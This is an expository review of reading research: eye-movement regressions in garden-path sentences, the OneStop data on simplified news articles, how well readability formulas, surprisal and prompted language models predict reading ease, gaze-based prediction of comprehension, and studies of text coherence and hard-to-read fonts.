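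Wilcox and colleagues tested this on three sets of English eye-tracking data and on texts in six languages from three language families. The higher the PMI of two words, the more often readers went back from one to the other. Negative PMI values did not help predict regressions. Readers were also more likely to go back from one word to another when the words were close together, rare, or unlikely in context. The results suggest that when people return to a particular word in ordinary text, they are usually looking for support for what they have just read.

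However, PMI measures how well two words go together and does not directly measure grammar. In "While Mary bathed the baby spat up on the bed", "baby" and "spat" go together well. A reader might look back from "spat" to "baby" because they had mistaken the baby for the object of "bathed", and the analysis would count this as a search for support. It therefore cannot rule out that some regressions between well-matched words are attempts to repair a mistake.

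### What rereading achieves

The best evidence that people need to be able to look back comes from *Don't Believe What You Read (Only Once)* (Schotter, Tran and Rayner, 2014). In this experiment, 40 students read sentences either normally or with a trailing mask, which replaced each word with x's once their eyes had moved past it. They could still look back, but there was nothing to reread. They understood the masked sentences less well, and the loss was similar for ambiguous and plain sentences. The plain sentences were presumably unambiguous versions of the ambiguous ones, since the published data record (Schotter, Tran and Rayner, 2015) indicates that they analysed only the 40 garden-path items.

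Mikulak's article about the experiment, *Don't Believe What You Read Only Once*, reports that under normal display, students understood about as much when they had regressed as when they had not. Students probably went back mainly when they had missed something, and rereading may have brought them up to the level of those who had missed nothing, so equal comprehension in the normal readings does not mean that rereading was useless.

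Christianson and colleagues also used masks to hide parts of the sentence during rereading, and asked questions about what each sentence meant. Readers often misinterpreted the garden-path sentences, and no measure of rereading predicted better comprehension. Paape and Vasishth cite a 2017 study from Christianson's group with the same result. After rereading a garden-path sentence beginning "Since Jay always jogs a mile and a half seems", people often still believed that Jay always jogs that far.

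Christianson's group distinguishes revisionary rereading, which changes an interpretation, from confirmatory rereading, which checks one. Paape and Vasishth tested the distinction using self-paced reading with one key to go forward and another to go back. A badly aimed eye movement can't press a key, so every regression is deliberate. At "wondered" in the version with the comma, readers went back 2% of the time, compared with 18% in an earlier eye-tracking experiment with the same kind of sentence.

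Paape and Vasishth kept data from 193 people across two identical experiments. The participants read 24 sentences like the one about the striker, along with other sentences, and judged whether each was acceptable. The table shows what the readers did after reaching the word that settles the structure.

| Reading pattern | Share of readings without the comma | Accepted without the comma | Accepted with the comma |
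|---|---|---|---|
| No rereading | 64% | 45% | 85% |
| Finished, then reread from the start | 6% | 45% | 72% |
| Went back to the ambiguous verb, then forward | 4% | 25% | 79% |
| Other rereading | 26% | 27% | 72% |

The third row is the pattern that selective reanalysis predicts. It was rare, and only 57 of the 193 people ever used it. If it had helped them find the right structure, they should have accepted more sentences when they used it, but they accepted only 25%, compared with 45% when they did not reread. Paape and Vasishth conclude that people were mostly confirming either their first interpretation or their impression that the sentence was ungrammatical.

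Some readers who went back may have been checking for the comma. Thirteen people rejected every sentence that lacked one, and they went back to the verb in 10% of those readings, compared with 4% for everyone else. Checking for a comma would still be confirmatory rereading. More seriously, people who reread had probably found the sentence harder to begin with, while those who did not reread include people who had never misread it. The lower acceptance after rereading therefore doesn't show that rereading worsened anyone's understanding, or even that it failed to help.

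In *Deconstructing sentence disambiguation by joint latent modeling of reading paradigms*, Paape, Linzen and Vasishth (2026) tried to separate these groups with a statistical model of six experiments. The model estimates how often readers were inattentive, how often they were misled, and how often they then recovered. It also allows for covert reanalysis, in which a reader pauses and reworks the sentence without looking back. Misled readers reread in an estimated 19–31% of cases, and the model assumes that the rest attempted covert reanalysis. Rereading succeeded an estimated 67–74% of the time, and covert reanalysis 40–43%.

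These estimates suggest that rereading helps a good deal, but they may be too high. Paape and colleagues report that the model overestimates how often people interpreted ambiguous sentences correctly after rereading and underestimates how often people misinterpreted them without rereading. In the table, people accepted only 25–45% of the sentences without a comma after rereading, although the model also covers a milder kind of garden path from which readers recover more easily.

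### How the results fit together

The trailing mask prevented readers from repairing grammatical mistakes, but it also prevented them from going back for words they had skipped or overshot. That would reduce comprehension of plain and ambiguous sentences alike, as happened in the experiment. The mask may also have been distracting. So it is possible that people depend on regressions to recover missed or forgotten words, as Schotter and colleagues' results suggest, while regressions seldom correct a misreading of the grammar, as Christianson's group found.

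Readers may also try to repair a misreading more often than they succeed. Timkey and colleagues point out that a wrong answer after rereading could come from a reader who tried to reanalyse the sentence and failed. This would explain why readers look back at the ambiguous verb more often than chance would predict but gain so little from it.

Comprehension questions can also make recovery look rarer than it is. A reader might understand the grammar of the sentence about the striker and still answer that the team trained the striker, because teams usually train their players. Paape and colleagues estimate that readers make this kind of inference 23–37% of the time. Slattery and colleagues (2013) argue that readers can build the correct structure while the first misreading lingers. They also cite earlier work linking readers' working memory to how often they answered such questions correctly.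 Some people who gave wrong answers after rereading may therefore have repaired the grammar.

### What a regression rate shows about confusion

We can infer very little from a single regression. Timkey and colleagues' result means that a regression from the critical word is 1.92 times as likely in a garden path as in its control. If half the sentences in an experiment are garden paths, a regression from that word raises the probability that the sentence is a garden path from 50% to 66% (1.92/2.92). In a text where only one sentence in a hundred is a garden path, the same regression would raise it from 1% to 1.9%.

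Regression rates from many readers are more useful, especially when they come from two versions of the same sentence. If people go back from "wondered" twice as often without the comma, and the readers and typeface are comparable, then the missing comma is causing the extra regressions. An editor could reasonably conclude that the sentence needs the comma. The comparison works best for long regressions from a particular word, since a rate for a whole page also includes corrections and checks. A higher rate for one person than for another could just reflect a difference in how they read.

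It is risky to conclude from a low rate of rereading that people have understood. In Paape and Vasishth's experiments, people did not accept about 60% of the sentences without a comma. In nearly three-fifths of those cases, they had noticed that something was wrong and rejected the sentence without rereading. Some readers did the same with passages in which a barking animal turned out to be a kitten.

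Other readers don't notice the problem at all. In *Recovery from misinterpretations* (2020), 96 adults judged whether sentences made sense. One was "The ball was crowded", in which "ball" seems to mean a toy until "crowded" shows that it means a dance. Readers did not always reinterpret the ambiguous word, and those who detected the problem and reinterpreted the sentence took extra time. Here the extra time was a sign that a reader was recovering, and a reader who went smoothly past "crowded" might have understood less.

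Timkey and colleagues' figures suggest that this may be common in garden-path sentences too. Paape and colleagues estimate that covert reanalysis takes 441–494 ms. If so, the average slowdown of 17 ms among readers who moved forward could come from only about 4% of them reworking the sentence at that word. The slowdown on the next word was similarly small. Most of the others had either understood the sentence correctly from the start, put off the repair until later, or carried on with the wrong interpretation. Their eye movements at those words cannot show which. An edit that reduces regressions may therefore have made the sentence clearer or made the confusion easier to miss. To find out, researchers have to ask readers what the sentence meant.

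## Which measures show that a text has been made easier to read?

When language teachers simplified newspaper articles, native English speakers spent about 12 ms less on each word they fixated, and non-native speakers about 32 ms less. Average surprisal and average word length are among the best predictors of how much easier a particular rewrite is to read, though neither predicts it closely. Some well-known readability formulas and a commercial scoring system commonly used in American schools do worse.

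### Separating wording from topic

Suppose people read an article about bond markets more slowly than one about a lost dog. The bond article could be badly written, but its readers may also know little about bonds or find them boring. It probably contains long, rare words such as "collateral", because its subject requires them. A formula that counts long words would therefore rate the bond article as harder, in agreement with the reading times. But the rating might reflect only the topic, which an editor can't change.

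Comparing two versions of the same article avoids most of this problem. Both versions are about bonds, so a difference in reading time comes mainly from the wording. Gruteke Klein and colleagues mention an early example, a 1957 study by Klare, Shuford and Nichols that used an eye-tracking device to compare easy and hard versions of the same passages. The versions still differ somewhat in content, because people who simplify a text usually leave out some details, which might make it more or less interesting.

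### The OneStop data

The largest comparison of this kind uses *OneStop*, a collection of eye-movement recordings from the LaCC Lab at the Technion in Israel. The texts are the 30 *Guardian* articles described earlier, in their original form and as simplified by teachers for a language-learning website. The originals have 19,425 words in 162 paragraphs, and the simplified versions have 15,737, or 19% fewer.

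The 360 people in OneStop are native speakers of English. *Language Proficiency Assessment from Eye Movements in Naturalistic Passage Reading* describes a companion dataset, OneStopL2, which adds 278 people with ten first languages, for a total of 638 adults. Each person read ten articles one paragraph at a time and answered a multiple-choice question after each paragraph. Everyone read 27 original paragraphs and 27 simplified ones, with the version of each paragraph chosen at random, so fast and slow readers contributed about equally to the averages for both versions. Nearly half the participants saw the question before the paragraph, and the scores performed much the same for them.

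The 12 ms reduction for native speakers is only about a twentieth of an average fixation. In analyses of individual readers, 42% of native speakers and 66% of non-native speakers read the simplified paragraphs significantly faster. More may have benefited, because a small gain is hard to detect when each person reads 27 paragraphs of each kind.

### What the formulas count

Most readability formulas combine a measure of word difficulty with a measure of sentence length. Flesch's 1948 formula, Flesch Reading Ease, uses syllables for the first:

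score = 206.836 − 84.6 × (syllables / words) − 1.015 × (words / sentences)

Higher Flesch Reading Ease scores mean easier texts. "The committee praised the laconic mayor yesterday" has 7 words and 14 syllables, so it scores 31. Replacing "laconic" with "quiet" raises the score to 43, and replacing it with "terse" raises it to 55. The version with "terse" scores higher because the word has one syllable, although "quiet" is much more common and most people would probably find it easier.

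The Flesch–Kincaid formula of 1975 uses the same two ingredients to estimate an American school grade:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

The *Guardian* articles average 20.8 words per sentence in the original versions and 16.9 in the simplified ones. This difference alone lowers the Flesch–Kincaid grade by 1.5. A writer could get the same reduction by adding full stops without changing any words. The Coleman–Liau index counts letters and sentences per 100 words and gives much less weight to sentence length, so the same change lowers its grade by only 0.3. The Dale–Chall score combines sentence length with the percentage of difficult words.

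Gruteke Klein and colleagues also tested two commercial systems. Lexile, which is common in American schools, combines word frequency with sentence length. TextEvaluator, from the Educational Testing Service, uses many linguistic features and is designed to match people's judgements of how advanced a text is.

The traditional formulas and Lexile were derived from comprehension data, such as how many test questions pupils answered correctly. A formula could therefore predict reading ease poorly and still be useful for judging which pupils would understand a text.

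### How to test a score

A good score should change most for the paragraphs that benefit most from simplification. Gruteke Klein and colleagues test this as follows:

1. For each paragraph, they average a reading measure, such as words read per second, over everyone who read the original. They do the same for everyone who read the simplified version.
2. They subtract one average from the other to find how much easier the paragraph became.
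3. They calculate the readability score of both versions and subtract again.
4. They correlate the two sets of differences across all 162 paragraphs.

Suppose that simplifying one paragraph raises reading speed from 4.0 to 4.4 words per second and lowers its Flesch–Kincaid grade from 12 to 9. Simplifying another raises reading speed only from 4.0 to 4.1 but lowers the grade from 12 to 8. The formula correctly shows that both paragraphs became easier, but it is wrong about which improved more. If this happened often, the correlation between the drop in grade and the gain in speed would be low. A correlation of 1 would mean that the drop in grade perfectly predicted the gain in speed, and 0 would mean that it didn't help predict it.

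*Readability Formulas, Systems and LLMs are Poor Predictors of Reading Ease* (Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports correlations for several reading measures, based on 611 readers. The table gives the absolute value of each correlation for whole paragraphs. Entropy is a language model's average uncertainty about the next word.

| Score | Reading speed | First-pass reading time | First-pass regressions |
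|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Word length | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Entropy | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Word frequency | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Coleman–Liau | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Dale–Chall | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Flesch–Kincaid | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| TextEvaluator | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Lexile | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Six prompted language models | 0.09–0.28 | 0.13–0.33 | 0.01–0.06 |

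With 162 paragraphs, a correlation below about 0.15 could easily be due to chance, so Lexile's correlation with reading speed is indistinguishable from zero. Surprisal has the highest correlation, at 0.40, but it accounts for only 16% of the variation in how much faster people read the simplified paragraphs. Part of the rest is noise in the reading times, which no score could predict.

The title of the 2025 version slightly overstates the case against the formulas. Coleman–Liau and Flesch Reading Ease both predicted changes in first-pass reading time better than surprisal did. With so few paragraphs, even the gap between surprisal and Flesch Reading Ease for reading speed (0.40 and 0.27) could be due to chance. A second analysis, of 790 pairs of matching sentences, gives stronger evidence for surprisal. Surprisal's correlation with reading speed was 0.37, compared with 0.24 for Flesch Reading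 Ease, 0.14 for Flesch–Kincaid and 0.04 for Lexile.

Coleman–Liau probably did well because it is close to a measure of word length. Across the teachers' edits, changes in a paragraph's average word length had a correlation of about 0.9 with changes in its Coleman–Liau grade, but only about 0.3 with changes in its Flesch–Kincaid grade. Flesch–Kincaid and Lexile both depend heavily on sentence length, and their changes correlated at about 0.8. Sentence length seems to be a poor guide to how much an edit reduces reading effort per word.

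More direct measures of grammar did no better. Integration cost, which depends on the distance between grammatically related words, had a correlation of 0.02 with reading speed. Embedding depth, which measures how deeply the parts of a sentence are nested, had a correlation of 0.15. Grammar may still affect reading, because the originals were professionally edited news articles, which probably had few sentences complex enough for a simpler structure to make much difference.

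Only surprisal and entropy had correlations above 0.2 with regressions. Word length and word frequency predicted reading speed fairly well but were almost useless for predicting regressions, so they would give an editor little help in judging whether a rewrite will reduce rereading.

### Asking for a rating

The prompted language models in the table come from 2024 and 2025 and include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers gave each model a text and asked which school grade it would suit, from 1 to 12. The models did about as badly when asked for a score from 1 to 100, so the coarseness of the 12-grade scale doesn't seem to explain the poor results. Across all the prompts, the correlations with total reading time ranged from 0.02 to 0.29, though newer models may do better.

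The surprisal values came from Pythia 70M, a tiny model by current standards, yet they were a better guide to reading ease than the ratings that much larger models produced. One plausible reason is that a text's suitability for 12-year-olds depends on its subject and on what children of that age have learned, while reading times depend on the words people read one after another.

People's own judgements have a similar weakness. CARES, one of the formulas in the study, is based on asking people which of two texts they had read more quickly. Its correlation with actual changes in reading speed was only 0.03 for paragraphs. For single sentences it was 0.26, which was still lower than the correlation for average word length. People may not notice how fast they are reading, or they may confuse speed with how much they enjoyed a text.

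### Why the formulas look better across different topics

The researchers also ran the more usual test, correlating each score with reading ease across all the texts without pairing the versions. Most of the formulas looked better on this test. For total reading time in paragraphs, the correlation rose by 0.24 for Lexile, 0.23 for Dale–Chall, 0.13 for Flesch–Kincaid and 0.11 for Flesch Reading Ease. It rose by only 0.04 for surprisal and did not rise for entropy.

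The likely reason is that topic affects both the formulas and the reading times. An article about bond markets has longer words and takes longer to read than an article about a lost dog. A formula can rank those two correctly even if it could not identify which of two articles about bonds is easier to read. Pairing texts on the same topic removes this effect.

Another reason is that different articles vary more in difficulty than two versions of one article do, and correlations tend to be higher when the values are more spread out. But if that were the whole explanation, the correlations for surprisal and entropy should have been higher too.

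For total reading time in paragraphs, the correlation rose between the two tests by 0.17 for word frequency and 0.13 for word length, about as much as for the Flesch formulas. Gruteke Klein and colleagues describe both measures as fairly stable, along with surprisal and entropy, but this overstates how stable word frequency and word length were here. Surprisal may be less sensitive to topic because it takes context into account. For example, "collateral" is a rare word wherever it appears, but it becomes much easier to predict once an article has mentioned loans and bonds.

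### Surprisal as a readability score

Surprisal has some practical advantages over the readability formulas. Anyone with a small language model can compute it, it works on single sentences, and it needs no list of difficult words. Surprisal from stronger models predicts reading times less well, but the choice of model affects the results less than this would suggest.

Gruteke Klein and colleagues tested 32 language models with 70 million to 13 billion parameters. For unpaired sentences, the fitted trend implies that the correlation with total reading time was about 0.25 lower for the model that predicted the text best than for the one that predicted it worst. With paired sentences, the difference was only about 0.11, and for regressions it almost disappeared. The choice of model should therefore matter less when comparing two drafts of the same text than when comparing texts on different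 subjects.

Researchers who build language models often report perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal in bits. A rise in average surprisal from 4 to 5 bits increases perplexity by 16, from 16 to 32, while a rise from 5 to 6 bits increases it by 32, from 32 to 64. If the effect of probability on reading time is logarithmic, both rises should add about the same reading time. As expected, surprisal predicted reading ease better than perplexity did.

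However, the drop in surprisal alone explains little of the 12 ms saved per word. By the earlier calculation, it should save at most about 1 ms. That estimate covers only first-pass time and assumes that word length and frequency stay the same, but the teachers also chose shorter and more common words. Paragraphs that gained more common words also tended to fall in surprisal (the two changes had a correlation of about 0.7). Surprisal thus works as a readability score partly because it reflects several improvements that tend to occur together. If someone lowered surprisal without making the other improvements, readers might save much less time. Average surprisal can also hide a garden-path sentence, because surprisal greatly underestimates the rereading that Timkey and colleagues measured.

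A simplified version can score as easier on the formulas but harder on surprisal. In a collection of matched sentences from English Wikipedia and Simple English Wikipedia, the simple versions have shorter sentences and more common words, but their average surprisal is slightly higher, at 5.98 bits against 5.91. Other researchers had found that about half the pairs were mismatched or had a simple version that was no simpler than the original. Without reading times for these sentences, it is hard to know whether surprisal or the formulas better reflect how difficult they are to read.

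Surprisal agrees moderately well with teachers' judgements of how easy a text is. *Surprisal Takes It All* (2025), the first version of the study by Gruteke Klein's team, compares surprisal with teachers' ratings of 4,724 school texts. Texts that teachers rated easier tended to have lower surprisal, with a correlation of magnitude 0.43. But the texts are on different subjects, so topic could explain some of the agreement.

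There is less evidence from other languages. *Where Patients Slow Down* reports on people who read seven French texts, some of them medical, in original or simplified versions. The correlation between surprisal and early reading measures reached 0.26, and small models again gave the highest values. The effect of surprisal was strongest in the original clinical passages and about 20% smaller after simplification, so an extra bit of surprisal may slow readers less in an easy text than in a hard one. Entropy from the larger models had a weak negative correlation with reading times (about −0.13), perhaps because people skimmed when they could not tell what was coming next. Entropy is therefore risky to use alone as a readability score, since in some texts a high value may go with faster reading.

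### From easier to better

OneStop gives only limited support for treating a score that predicts reading ease as a score for good writing, partly because all its articles are news. Part of a newspaper's job is to report things that readers did not expect, and an edit that removes an unexpected fact may well lower surprisal. A contract has to be exact and a novel may depend on unusual words, so easy reading could matter less in both than in a news story.

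The edits also come from one source. The teachers who made them relied on experience and judgement, without fixed guidelines or a target score, and were writing for people learning English. Their edits were probably sensible on the whole, and a measure that detects the benefits of such edits might fail on edits made by a computer program or by a writer trying to improve the score. The readers were also all adults, although schools use readability scores mainly for children.

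The simplified versions are also shorter, which reduces reading time much more than the time saved on each word does. The average paragraph lost 23 words, which would save about 5.8 seconds for someone who reads at 250 ms per word. Reading each of the remaining 97 words 12 ms faster would save at most another 1.2 seconds. None of the measures in the table can show whether the 23 words were padding or information the reader needed.

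OneStop has less deletion than two other widely used collections of simplified text, so it may lose fairly little content. Adding text can also help readers. *The Fewer Splits are Better* (2023) describes a 1991 study by Ross and colleagues in which students reading in a second language answered more questions correctly when explanations were added to the texts, even though this made the texts longer. The explanations would probably have worsened those texts' scores on a measure based on time per paragraph.

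The most basic limit of this test is that its only standard is reading ease. Gruteke Klein and colleagues set out to find which scores predict ease, which they present as one aspect of readability alongside others, such as how much people remember. Suppose an editor changes "The minister denied meeting the lobbyist" to "The minister did not meet the lobbyist". The new version may well be easier to read, but it states the minister's claim as fact. To measure quality, researchers could keep the paired versions but compare them in other ways, such as by checking each for errors or asking its readers what the minister had said.

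## Is text that reads faster understood and remembered better?

Adult native speakers read simplified news articles slightly faster than the originals, but they answer only a few more comprehension questions correctly. Their eye movements give some indication of how well they read in general, but very little of whether they have understood a particular paragraph. Extra effort can help when readers use it to work out how ideas are connected, but having to decipher an awkward font doesn't seem to help.

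### Faster reading, similar scores

In *The Effect of Text Simplification on Reading Fluency and Reading Comprehension*, Gruteke Klein, Shubi and colleagues (2025) compared speed and comprehension for the 180 native speakers in OneStop who did not see the questions in advance. Simplification raised their reading speed from 4.6 to 4.8 words per second. They answered 80.0% of questions correctly after the original paragraphs and 82.4% after the simplified ones, taking 9.5 seconds per answer in both cases. The gain in accuracy is statistically significant but small, at about one more correct answer per 40 questions.

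Simplification reduced comprehension errors proportionally more than it reduced time per fixated word. Readers made errors on 20.0% of questions about the originals and 17.6% of questions about the simplified versions. This is a difference of only 2.4 percentage points, but it means about 12% fewer errors. Time per fixated word fell by about 4%.

Individual comprehension scores can't show how many readers benefited from simplification. Only 2% of readers understood the simplified versions significantly better, while 42% read them significantly faster. But each reader fixated roughly 2,000 words in each version and answered only 27 questions about it. Someone who got 22 questions right for the originals would have needed a perfect score on the simplified versions for a standard test to count the improvement as significant. The 2% are four people, which is about how many would appear to improve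 by luck if simplification helped nobody.

A ceiling effect could also hide some of the benefit, since a reader who scores 95% on the originals can gain at most five points. Consistent with this, readers with low scores on the originals gained the most, with a correlation of magnitude 0.66 between original score and gain. But much of that correlation could arise by chance. Some people score badly on the originals because they were unlucky with the questions, and they will tend to do better on the next set regardless of simplification. If scores on the two versions vary equally and have a correlation of r, the correlation between original score and gain is −√((1 − r)/2) even when simplification has no effect on anyone. With r = 0.5, it is −0.5.

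OneStop's comprehension questions are better than most. Shubi, Meiri and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fine-Grained Prediction of Reading Comprehension from Eye Movements* that some large eye-tracking datasets include only simple questions that check whether people are paying attention. Each OneStop question has one right answer and three kinds of wrong answer: one that reflects a misunderstanding of the relevant passage, one that comes from another part of the paragraph, and one with no support in the text. Readers who had not seen the question beforehand chose these 10.3%, 5.8% and 2.7% of the time, respectively. Blind guessing would have made all three equally popular, so most of the errors probably came from partial understanding.

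A more serious weakness is that the same questions had to work for both versions, so they could cover only information that the teachers had kept. If a simplified paragraph omits a qualification, the questions can't show that its readers missed it. Readers also answered immediately, so the scores show little about what they remembered a week later.

The same readers did not improve in both speed and comprehension, as they should have if the two were closely linked. Slower readers gained more speed than fast ones (a correlation of 0.37) but no more comprehension (0.02), while low scorers gained comprehension but no more speed than high scorers (0.09). Each person answered so few questions that the analysis could have missed a modest link. The effects also varied a lot between paragraphs. Simplification significantly reduced time per fixated word in 72 of the 162 paragraphs and increased it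 in 34, and it significantly improved comprehension in seven.

Most of these readers were university students reading news in their own language, so they had few comprehension problems that simplification could solve. Gruteke Klein and colleagues cite studies in which simplification generally improved comprehension for second-language readers. French second-graders read simplified texts faster and understood them better, and the weaker readers benefited most. Simplification is more likely to improve both reading ease and comprehension when the original text is too hard for its readers.

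### What eye movements show about a reader

Other research compares readers rather than texts, testing whether people who understand a text well move their eyes differently. *What Eye Movements Reveal About Later Comprehension of Long Connected Texts* (Southwell et al., 2020) reports three studies with 381 readers in total. People read either one text of 6,500 words or up to eight texts of 1,000 words, and answered multiple-choice questions roughly half an hour later. A statistical model predicted each person's score from their eye movements, and its predictions correlated with the actual scores at 0.36 to 0.38, or about 14% of the variance. In all three studies, people who made more and shorter fixations scored higher.

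The evidence on rereading is less consistent. *Eye movement programming and reading accuracy* (Inhoff, Gregg and Radach, 2018) divided eye movements into those that take in new text and those that correct a difficulty. Only the corrective movements were linked to how accurately people answered questions about other material. One group of weak readers took in new text normally but made too few corrections. Yet Mézière and colleagues report that corrective movements did not significantly predict scores in Southwell's studies. They suggest that method may explain the difference, since Inhoff's team combined several measures into one and Southwell's team used them separately. The texts also differed, as Inhoff's participants read single sentences, while Southwell's read thousands of words and had many more reasons to look back.

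Mézière and colleagues tested whether eye movements could predict how well people retell a story. Their 62 participants read nine stories of about 950 words. They read the first three with no further task and retold each of the other six from memory. On average, people recalled about 28% of the ideas in a story. Those who read faster recalled less. So did those who made longer fixations, shorter forward jumps and more regressions, once the other measures were taken into account. Reading speed alone explained 10% of the variance in recall, and all nine measures together explained 36%.

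Mézière's group had earlier given other readers three standard comprehension tests. The table compares the results with those for story recall. "Higher" means people who showed more of the behaviour in the first column tended to score higher. A dash means the measure was not among the best predictors for that test.

| Behaviour | Questions with the text still available | Questions after reading aloud, text removed | Supplying a missing word | Retelling a story |
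|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster reading | Higher | – | Higher | Lower |
| More regressions | – | – | Higher | Lower |
| Longer total reading time | – | Lower | – | Higher |
| Longer forward jumps | – | Higher | – | Higher |

No measure was useful for all the tests, and three of the four in the table changed direction from one test to another. This may be because a reader who can look back at the text loses little by reading quickly the first time, while one who must retell the story from memory may forget whatever they rushed through. But the measures overlap heavily, and each result describes the effect of one measure with the others held constant, so its direction can change when the statistical model includes different measures.

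These results are also hard to apply to texts. In one analysis, Mézière's team used eye movements from stories people read without a task to predict how well they retold *different* stories. The predictions were about as accurate as those based on eye movements from the retold stories, so the eye movements must have reflected lasting differences between people, such as reading skill or how carefully they usually read. Measuring these differences helps identify students who need support, but it doesn't show an editor which paragraph readers failed to understand.

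### Can gaze show that someone missed the point?

Gaze data would help the editor only if it could predict whether a particular person will correctly answer a particular question about a particular paragraph. Some questions are harder than others, so any test of this needs a text-only baseline, a program that makes the same prediction without gaze data.

A program that receives gaze data could score well at predicting whether readers answer correctly without using that data, because some questions are easier than others. Suppose 100 people answer two questions, and 90 get the first right but only 50 get the second right. A program that predicts everyone will get the first right and the second wrong correctly identifies 90 of the 140 right answers (64%) and 50 of the 60 wrong ones (83%). The average of the two percentages, known as balanced accuracy, is 74%, even though the program has no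 information about the readers. Balanced accuracy is useful here because about 81% of answers in OneStop are right, so always predicting a right answer would be 81% accurate overall but would have a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

Shubi and colleagues made this comparison with eight programs that used gaze, some of which also processed the text with a language model. The table shows balanced accuracy across all their tests.

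| Program | Ordinary reading | Reading with the question known |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicts a right answer | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Gaze without text | 51.1–52.2 | 51.2–52.7 |
| Text without gaze | 58.7 | 57.1 |
| Best program using both | 59.2 | 58.0 |

The best program that used gaze beat the text-only baseline by 0.5 points in ordinary reading and 0.9 points when people knew the question. Neither overall gain was statistically significant, and picking the best of eight programs usually makes it look slightly better than it is. Most of the programs that used gaze did worse than the text-only baseline.

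Gaze helped more in the harder task of predicting which of the four answers a person would choose. On paragraphs not seen in training, the text-only program did about as well as chance (25%), while the best program with gaze was right 29.4% of the time in ordinary reading and 30.3% when people knew the question, both significant gains. Eye movements carry some information about what a person took from a paragraph, but far too little to replace a comprehension question.

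More recent work has not changed this much. Lee, Go and colleagues (2026), in *LEXIC*, built a small program that predicts whether readers in OneStop answered questions correctly, using their gaze and the length and frequency of the words they fixated. Its score is the probability that it ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The program scored 0.529 on new texts and 0.554 on new readers. Without the word features, it scored 0.520 on new texts and 0.521 on new readers. Earlier programs that combine gaze with large pretrained language models reached 0.56 to 0.63 on a shared set of tests, *EyeBench* (Shubi, Reich and colleagues, 2025).

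Lee and colleagues compared their program only with others that use gaze, so there is no 2026 figure for how much gaze adds to text. Most of the program's advantage with new readers came from the word features. The program had been trained on data from other people reading the same paragraphs, so the words may have helped it identify paragraphs with hard questions.

The same problem affects a study of longer-term memory. *Going Deep and Far* (Caruso, Peacock and colleagues, 2022) tracked the gaze of 147 students as they read five texts about research methods. The students answered factual questions and questions that required them to connect ideas, some during reading and some at least a week later. The study used gaze to predict which answers would be correct, on a scale where perfect predictions score 1 and guessing scores the share of questions that students answered correctly. For factual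 questions after the delay, predictions from gaze scored 0.75. Guessing scored 0.68, as did predictions from only the student's reading rate, the order of the texts and the eye tracker's calibration error. For questions about connections after the delay, the scores were 0.71 with gaze, 0.65 with the simpler information and 0.64 for guessing.

Gaze during reading thus predicted memory a week later about as well as it predicted immediate answers. But Caruso and colleagues did not account for the difficulty of the texts and questions, and their program had seen other students read the same pages, so it could have associated certain fixation patterns with pages that had hard questions. One of the program's four most useful kinds of information was calibration error, which measures how accurately the equipment locates a person's gaze. Caruso's team suggest that it may reflect how attentive a student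 was, which has no direct bearing on whether the page was clear.

### When a less coherent text teaches more

So far, effort has looked like a cost that may or may not come with better understanding. In some circumstances, it seems to cause better understanding. The best-known evidence comes from McNamara, Kintsch and colleagues (1996), in *Are Good Texts Always Better?*

In their second experiment, school students read one of four versions of a text about heart disease. The researchers varied two kinds of coherence independently. They replaced unclear pronouns with nouns, explained unfamiliar terms and added linking words to make the sentences fit together better. They added headings and sentences that related each paragraph to the topic to make the whole text fit together better. Before the students read the text, the researchers also tested what they knew about the subject.

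To take a made-up example, the less coherent version might say, "The valve leaks. The heart becomes larger." The more coherent version would say, "Because the valve leaks, some blood flows backwards. The heart has to pump that blood again, so it becomes larger." Readers who know how the heart works can supply the step missing from the first version, but others will be left with two unconnected facts.

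After reading, the students recalled the text and answered questions about what it had stated. They also answered questions that required drawing inferences or solving new problems, and sorted key words into groups, which showed how they organised the ideas. Students who knew little about the subject learned more from the coherent text. Students who knew more did better on the inferences, problems and sorting after reading the least coherent text, but they had no such advantage in remembering what the text had stated. Coherence generally helped with remembering.

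McNamara and colleagues explain this by distinguishing memory for a text from an understanding of the situation it describes. When a text spells out every connection, a knowledgeable student can follow it without thinking much. Gaps make the student draw on existing knowledge to fill them, which ties the new facts to the old ones. A reader without that knowledge would not benefit from the gaps. The experiment did not track eye movements, so the extra thinking is inferred from the test scores, but it fits the pattern well.

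A later experiment suggests that the benefit is narrower than this. In *Reversing the Reverse Cohesion Effect*, O'Reilly and McNamara (2007) gave 143 college students either a more coherent or a less coherent text and measured their general comprehension skill. Only knowledgeable students with weaker comprehension skill did better with the less coherent text. Knowledgeable students who were also skilled readers did better with the coherent one, presumably because they look for connections anyway. Removing linking words to teach experts more would therefore be unwise, because many experts would learn less, as would beginners.

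### Hard-to-read fonts

If filling gaps can help people learn, perhaps any difficulty that slows them down can too. Diemand-Yauman, Oppenheimer and Vaughan (2011) tested this idea in *Fortune Favors the Bold (and the Italicized)* by changing only the font. In their first experiment, 28 people had 90 seconds to learn the features of three invented alien species. Some read the descriptions in large black Arial and others in smaller grey Comic Sans or Bodoni. About 15 minutes later, those who had read Arial answered 73% of questions correctly, and those who had read the harder fonts answered 87%.

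In the second experiment, with 222 students at a school, the researchers changed the fonts in teachers' worksheets and slides for some classes but not others. Students with the harder fonts did better on their ordinary classroom tests. The finding attracted a lot of interest because changing a font is free.

The evidence that hard-to-read text improves learning has not held up well. *Fortune Is Fickle* (Rummer, Schweppe and Schwede, 2016) repeated the alien experiment with some variations and found no benefit. *Null Effects of Perceptual Disfluency on Learning Outcomes in a Text-Based Educational Context* (Xie, Zhou and Liu, 2018) combined results from 25 articles, covering 3,135 participants. The average effect of hard-to-read text was −0.01 standard deviations on recall and 0.03 on applying what people had learned to new problems. People also took longer to study the text and felt less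 sure that they had learned it.

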